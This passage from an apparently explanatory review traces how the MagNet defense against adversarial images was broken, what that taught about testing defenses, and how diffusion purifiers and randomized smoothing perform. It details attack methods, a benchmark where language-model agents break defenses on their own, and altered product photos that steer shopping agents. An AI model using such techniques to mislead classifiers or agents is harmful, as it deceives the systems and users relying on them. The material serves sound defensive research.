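where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Making the classifier 10,000 times more accurate only doubles the distance.

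It's unclear how far this carries over to photographs. The attack found no errors when the data had fewer than 100 dimensions, although some may have existed. By one recent estimate, the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) studied more realistic images in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, and their results partly support Meng and Chen. They generated one dataset by shifting, slanting, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew its manifold. Ordinary adversarial examples left this manifold almost at a right angle. When they moved such an example to the nearest point on the manifold, they nearly always got the original image back, which is what a reformer is supposed to do. But they held the letter and font fixed at their true values during this step, and a real defense doesn't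 have access to the true letter.

Stutz and colleagues also built adversarial examples on the manifold by changing the internal representation from which a trained network generates an image. The resulting changes were meaningful, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar, whereas the changes in ordinary adversarial examples look like random noise. These on-manifold examples were harder to find and usually required larger changes to the image. Outside the font dataset, the researchers could only approximate the manifold, so some of these examples may lie slightly off it.

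Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold examples as ordinary generalization errors. Meng and Chen's definition of an adversarial example likewise excludes images that occur naturally, so they never claimed that MagNet would stop such images. The distinction doesn't help a user of the system, who gets a wrong label either way.

The estimate of 10 to 20 dimensions comes from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), which also suggests why so many off-manifold examples exist. Starting from random noise, they searched for images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier assigned to a given class with more than 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. By the same measure, natural images of the class varied in about 10. A region with so many dimensions passes close to almost any image.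 Salvatore and colleagues did not study MagNet, but their result implies that a detector and reformer would have to catch or undo changes that cause misclassification in nearly every direction in which an image can change, because an attacker needs only one that they miss.

The evidence therefore counts more heavily against MagNet's autoencoders than against its assumption that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. Ordinary ones do tend to, but once an attacker targeted the autoencoders, they could not reliably detect off-manifold images or move them back.

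### An attacker unaware of MagNet

Carlini and Wagner's attacker had to know that MagNet was in use. Lu and colleagues dropped this requirement and attacked only the undefended classifier, as Meng and Chen had done in their oblivious tests. They used the elastic-net attack, EAD, which adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁

With β = 0, this is the Carlini-Wagner attack. With a positive β, each step of the search resets any pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value, and shrinks larger changes by β. If β is 0.1, a change of 0.07 disappears and a change of 0.5 becomes 0.4. As a result, fewer pixels change, but some change a lot.

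On 1,000 MNIST images that the classifier had labeled correctly, EAD got past MagNet up to 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the Carlini-Wagner attack at its best confidence. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 80% and 52%. Meng and Chen had conjectured that MagNet's accuracy would carry over to attacks they had not tried, but it did not carry over to EAD, an oblivious attack. There was a hint of this in their own MNIST results, where MagNet did worst against the L0 attack, which also concentrates its changes in a few pixels.

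Lu and colleagues attribute EAD's success to the removal of changes to unimportant pixels. Greater distortion may also have helped. On MNIST, the mean L2 distortion of EAD's images at the highest success rate was 2.80, compared with 1.48 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. But more distortion alone would not have been enough, because the Carlini-Wagner attack did no better at higher confidence, where its distortion also increases. The published distortion figures need some caution because they give the same EAD images a mean L1 distortion of 0.43. This is impossible if both columns use the standard definitions, since L1 can never be smaller than L2.

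The MagNet that Lu and colleagues trained with the published settings was also weaker than the original. The difference was greatest on CIFAR-10, where the plain Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 52% of the time, compared with less than 20% in Meng and Chen's tests. EAD might therefore have succeeded less often against the original.

Meng helped them understand the training procedure and suggested ways to strengthen the defense. They tried adding two divergence detectors on MNIST, with temperatures of 10 and 40, and using the wider autoencoders, which have 256 filters per hidden layer. The table gives EAD's highest success rate against each version across all the settings they tried.

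| Version of MagNet | Accuracy on clean images | Highest EAD success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, default | 99.1% | 90.2% |
| MNIST, with divergence detectors | 97.8% | 55.6% |
| MNIST, with 256 filters | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| MNIST, with both | 97.6% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10, default | 83.3% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10, with 256 filters | 83.4% | 93.7% |

The divergence detectors helped most, but they more than doubled the error rate on clean digits and still let more than half of the attacks through. The wider autoencoders protected better against the Carlini-Wagner attack but worse against EAD, so a defender who tested only against Carlini-Wagner would have thought the change was an improvement. Training the autoencoders to minimize L1 error instead of L2 error didn't stop EAD either.

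### Language models as attackers

By 2025, breaking a version of MagNet no longer required a human expert. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) introduced *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether large language models can break published defenses on their own. The model receives a defense's source code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each pixel, and must write a program that produces adversarial images. The agent built for this task gets the defense to run, makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and then extends this to an iterative attack.

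One of the 51 real-world implementations in the benchmark was a version of MagNet in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. It labeled 71.1% of the images correctly before any attack. Five of the six model setups, including OpenAI's o1 and several based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, reduced its accuracy to between 0.1% and 0.4%. The sixth, GPT-4o, produced no result. An implementation counts as broken if an attack cuts its accuracy to less than half the original level. Only two other real-world implementations were broken by at least five setups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful model on this part of the benchmark, broke 11 of the 51. In the version of the paper that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published at the machine-learning conference ICML, the strongest ensemble of agents broke 37%.

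These were white-box attacks, so they add no evidence about Meng and Chen's grey-box claim. They do show that attacking MagNet had become cheap, since running the agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. The PyTorch version was less accurate on clean images than either of Meng and Chen's, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn that breaking one implementation does not definitively break the defense, because they may have used a simplified version or poor settings.

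The models' training data may also have included Carlini and Wagner's paper and code for breaking MagNet, which came out more than seven years earlier. Carlini, Rando and colleagues doubted that this mattered much across the benchmark, because giving a model the published attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate. They did not test this separately for MagNet.

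## What did the case teach about testing defenses, and did the idea survive?

MagNet's failure showed that researchers should test a defense against attacks designed to break it before calling it robust. They drew the same lesson from about thirty other defenses that they broke between 2017 and 2020. The idea of purification, which means cleaning an image before passing it to an unmodified classifier, survived. Diffusion models have replaced MagNet's small autoencoders and give some real protection, though much less than early tests suggested.

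### Attack the defense, not just the classifier

Carlini and Wagner ended their paper on MagNet by recommending that anyone who proposes a defense try adaptive white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of that defense, before claiming robustness. For defenses claimed to be secure only in the grey-box setting, they recommended training a copy of the defense, making adversarial examples that fool the copy, and testing them on the original. Meng and Chen's grey-box test had been a weak version of this, because each image targeted only one autoencoder.

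Earlier the same month, Carlini and Wagner had presented a fuller procedure in their study of ten other detectors. They began with a strong oblivious attack, which any serious defense should stop. If it failed, they ran a white-box attack on the detector and classifier together, with full knowledge of both. They thought a grey-box test was worth running only if the oblivious attack failed and the white-box attack succeeded, since an attacker with less knowledge can't do better than one with more.

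All ten detectors failed the white-box test. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One had caught 98.5% of the oblivious attack's images on MNIST, similar to MagNet's score. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly, they succeeded every time, with only 10% more distortion than they needed against the undefended classifier. They also found that the most obvious loss function for the attacker often made a detector look much stronger than it was, so an attack may fail only because the tester chose the wrong loss.

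### Why white-box tests can mislead

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them merely made gradients useless to the attacker, while the adversarial examples were still there to find. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, using a different technique for each of three problems:

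- Some defenses include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker runs the real step forward but computes the gradient through a smooth substitute. If a purifier's output looks much like its input, the substitute can simply be a function that returns its input unchanged.
- Some defenses are random, so the gradient for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).
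- Some defenses run a network many times in a row, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem to avoid differentiating through the whole loop.

Breaking MagNet required no special method for getting around unusable gradients. Athalye and colleagues cite its defeat only in passing, to support the point that ordinary gradients are often enough when a defense's cleaning step is smooth.

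They also listed five warning signs of useless gradients. One is that an attack fails on some images even with unlimited distortion, which would let the attacker replace the whole image. Other researchers came to treat the list as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it does not cover every case.

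Athalye and colleagues also recommend running many attacks and counting an image as safe only if it survives all of them. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 20 out of 100 and another fools images 21 to 40. Each leaves 80% accuracy on its own, but an attacker who can use both leaves only 60%. Meng and Chen reported each attack separately, so their table doesn't show the combined accuracy.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into general guidelines. Their discussion of principles doesn't name MagNet, but much of it applies. They tell designers to try as hard as possible to break their own defenses. Running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those attacks against older defenses. They also say that other researchers misused the study of ten detectors by citing it to justify testing only against oblivious attackers. Carlini and Wagner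 had included such attackers only to show that some defenses failed even against them, and regretted not saying so.

The guidelines also apply to attackers, who must defeat a defense under the conditions its designers claimed in order to break it. Carlini and Wagner's grey-box attack on MagNet met that standard.

By 2020, many designers were running adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but the attacks were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses dating from 2018 to 2020. MagNet was older and not among them. They read each paper for reasons the defense might fail, studied its code, and built an attack around the weakness they suspected. They thought some versions of the underlying techniques might still improve robustness.

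### From autoencoders to diffusion models

Two of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked closely resembled MagNet's reformer. One of them, PixelDefend, used a generative model to look for the most probable image within a small distance of the input. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% for changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value, and their attack reduced this to 9%.

Defense-GAN replaced each image with the closest one that a generator network could produce. On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, so a perfect version of the defense would have passed them to the classifier unchanged. The actual defense's search for the closest image was imperfect and changed these examples, so the attack failed. A second attack, aimed at the imperfect search, succeeded 45% of the time.

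Diffusion models came next. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in small steps, and can generate a new image by starting from pure noise. In 2022, Nie and colleagues used one as a purifier, called DiffPure. It first mixes the input x with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise level t rises. With pixel values from −1 to 1 and ᾱₜ = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while an adversarial change of 8/255 is about 0.06 on this scale. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result.

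Meng and Chen had decided against a reformer that added noise, but DiffPure adds noise to mask the perturbation and then uses a diffusion model to restore the image. The timestep t, which sets the amount of noise, is a compromise. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) explain in *NADD* that too much noise erases the image's content, and the model may then restore an image of a different class.

### Why these purifiers are hard to test

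An attacker can in principle compute gradients through a diffusion purifier, but this takes a lot of memory and time. Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds for DiffPure to clean one image from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, on a fast graphics processor. An attack with 100 steps that averages over 20 noise draws per step needs 2,000 such runs. Run one after another, these would take more than two hours per image, not counting the time to compute gradients. Researchers without the time or hardware for this use fewer steps or approximate the gradients, which makes the defense look stronger.

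The noise is a more fundamental obstacle. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that the changes that worked best under two different noise draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging gradients over many draws produced changes that had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack for a given draw. The average points toward a change that works moderately well on many versions of the purifier, but each image passes through just one version.

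Diffusion noise uses the same strategy as MagNet's random choice among autoencoders, but with far more options, which also differ much more. No one has found a shortcut around this noise as effective as Carlini and Wagner's attack on copies of MagNet.

### How much robustness is left

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. According to Liu and Wei, two later groups measured 46.84% and 45.83%, the first by computing gradients through the whole process and averaging over the noise. A third group measured 16.8% when the attacker knew the noise in advance. Liu and Wei found a similar pattern in their own tests, with changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet:

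| Test | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Attack without averaging | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Attack averaged over noise draws | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Attacker knows the noise | 23.7% | 29.5% |

Researchers disagree about which of these figures to use. The purifier draws its noise after the attacker has submitted the image, and Carlini and colleagues accept that a defense can keep fresh randomness secret. An attacker who knows the noise is therefore stronger than a real one, so 23.7% is probably too pessimistic. But 59.3% may be too optimistic, because it depends on how well the attack averages over the noise. Liu and Wei predict that a better-aligned attack, perhaps one that averages over many more draws, would lower that figure.

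Their experiments also cast doubt on the usual explanation of why purification works. MagNet's reformer was supposed to pull an altered image back toward the original. On CIFAR-10, diffusion purification instead increased the average L2 distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64. But with the noise held fixed, it shrank a neighborhood of images from radius 1.00 to 0.24. An adversarial image and its original then end up so close that the classifier often gives them the same label. Purifiers that compressed neighborhoods more also kept more accuracy when the attacker knew the noise.

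Purifiers with no randomness offer a cleaner test. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studied purifiers that compress and then reconstruct images. Under adaptive attacks of up to 4/255 on ImageNet, JPEG compression left a standard classifier with 5.2% accuracy. With a learned compression model, accuracy was 26.7% at the low-realism setting and 39.0% when the model was set to fill in realistic detail. Räber and colleagues argue that realism itself makes attacks harder, and that useless gradients don't explain the difference. But their attacks normally ran for only 10 steps, compared with 100 to 10,000 in Athalye and colleagues' work, so longer attacks might reduce these figures.

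Räber and colleagues also point out that Lee and Kim tested their own improved purifier only with the attack they had used to defeat DiffPure, and did not design a new attack for it.

Designers still report progress. Nguyen and colleagues reached 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with changes of up to 4/255. That is about two percentage points above the previous best. Their purifier takes 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 47 seconds for the strongest earlier one. They write that it doesn't rely on obfuscated gradients, but they also conjecture that its extra noise helps by deceiving white-box attackers. Liu and Wei separate that effect from real robustness, and the natural way to tell the two apart is to test with the noise held fixed.

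Switching at random between different purifiers may protect less than adding random noise within a single purifier. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made adversarial images against one diffusion purifier and tried them, unchanged, on eight other purifiers in front of the same classifier. With changes of up to 4/255, the images succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. That average includes weak purifiers such as simple filters and JPEG, so it is weak evidence about the best ones. Still, the attack closely resembles the one that broke MagNet, except that it used one stand-in purifier instead of 32 autoencoders. Wang and colleagues warn that switching at random among such defenses may fail.

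### Purifiers for AI agents

Purification has also moved beyond image classifiers. Some AI agents decide what to click by looking at an image of a web page, so a seller could alter a product photo to make an agent choose that product. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers against this attack in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. Their agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to pick a requested product from five on a shop page. The attacker could change each pixel value in the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, a change that is visible but leaves the product recognizable.

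Lin and colleagues first used attackers who knew the agent's model but not the defense. They call these attackers "grey-box", although the same attackers would count as oblivious in the MagNet tests. They then let the attacker optimize the image through the defense.

| Defense | Accuracy, attacker unaware of defense | Accuracy, attacker aware of defense |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
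| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Most of JPEG's protection had depended on the attacker not knowing about it. The diffusion purifier did much better, but Lin and colleagues treat its 57.5% as an upper bound, because the attack had to follow gradients through the denoiser and through fresh noise at every step, and a better attack could lower the figure. The test used only 60 pages, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 70%. The version with more noise resisted the attack best, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 5.3 percentage points instead of 3.0.

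The study also found a problem that had not shown up in tests on small photographs. Earlier diffusion purifiers shrink every input to 256 × 256 pixels. When the agent answered questions about text in photographs, this shrinking lowered its accuracy by 35.7 percentage points, even without an attack. Cleaning the image in tiles at full resolution lowered accuracy by only 4.0 percentage points.

### A guarantee from noise and voting

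All these figures depend on the attacks researchers tried, whereas randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so in 2020 Salman and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of the classifier. Carlini and different co-authors later used a diffusion model as the denoiser, and Liu and Wei credit this approach with non-trivial guarantees.

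The guarantee comes from the noise. If an attacker changes the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ. When the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that most of the votes can't change. If the winning label has a probability p of getting each vote on the original image, its probability on the altered image is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative function. This stays above one half, so the label keeps its majority, as long as

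‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, no change with an L2 distortion below 0.58 can alter the label. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet needed an average distortion of 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

The proof assumes nothing about the denoiser, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all its parameters. A poor denoiser only lowers p, which reduces the size of the change that the guarantee covers. Like MagNet, the method leaves the classifier unchanged and needs no adversarial examples for training. But it guarantees only that the label won't change, so an image that the system already mislabels stays mislabeled.

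The main drawback is the amount of computation. The defender doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a limited number of votes. With σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, 100 unanimous votes guarantee a distance of about 0.38, and 1,000 guarantee about 0.62. At 1.08 seconds per copy, the speed of Nguyen and colleagues' purifier, 1,000 votes would take 18 minutes, although a single-step denoiser would be much faster. Raising σ extends the guarantee but makes the copies harder to classify.

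The guaranteed distances are also small, typically smaller than changes people can't see, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). The difference is greatest for large images, where tiny changes to every pixel add up to a large L2 distortion. If every pixel value in a 224 × 224 color photograph changes by the same amount, an L2 guarantee of 0.58 covers only changes of less than 0.4 on the 0–255 scale.
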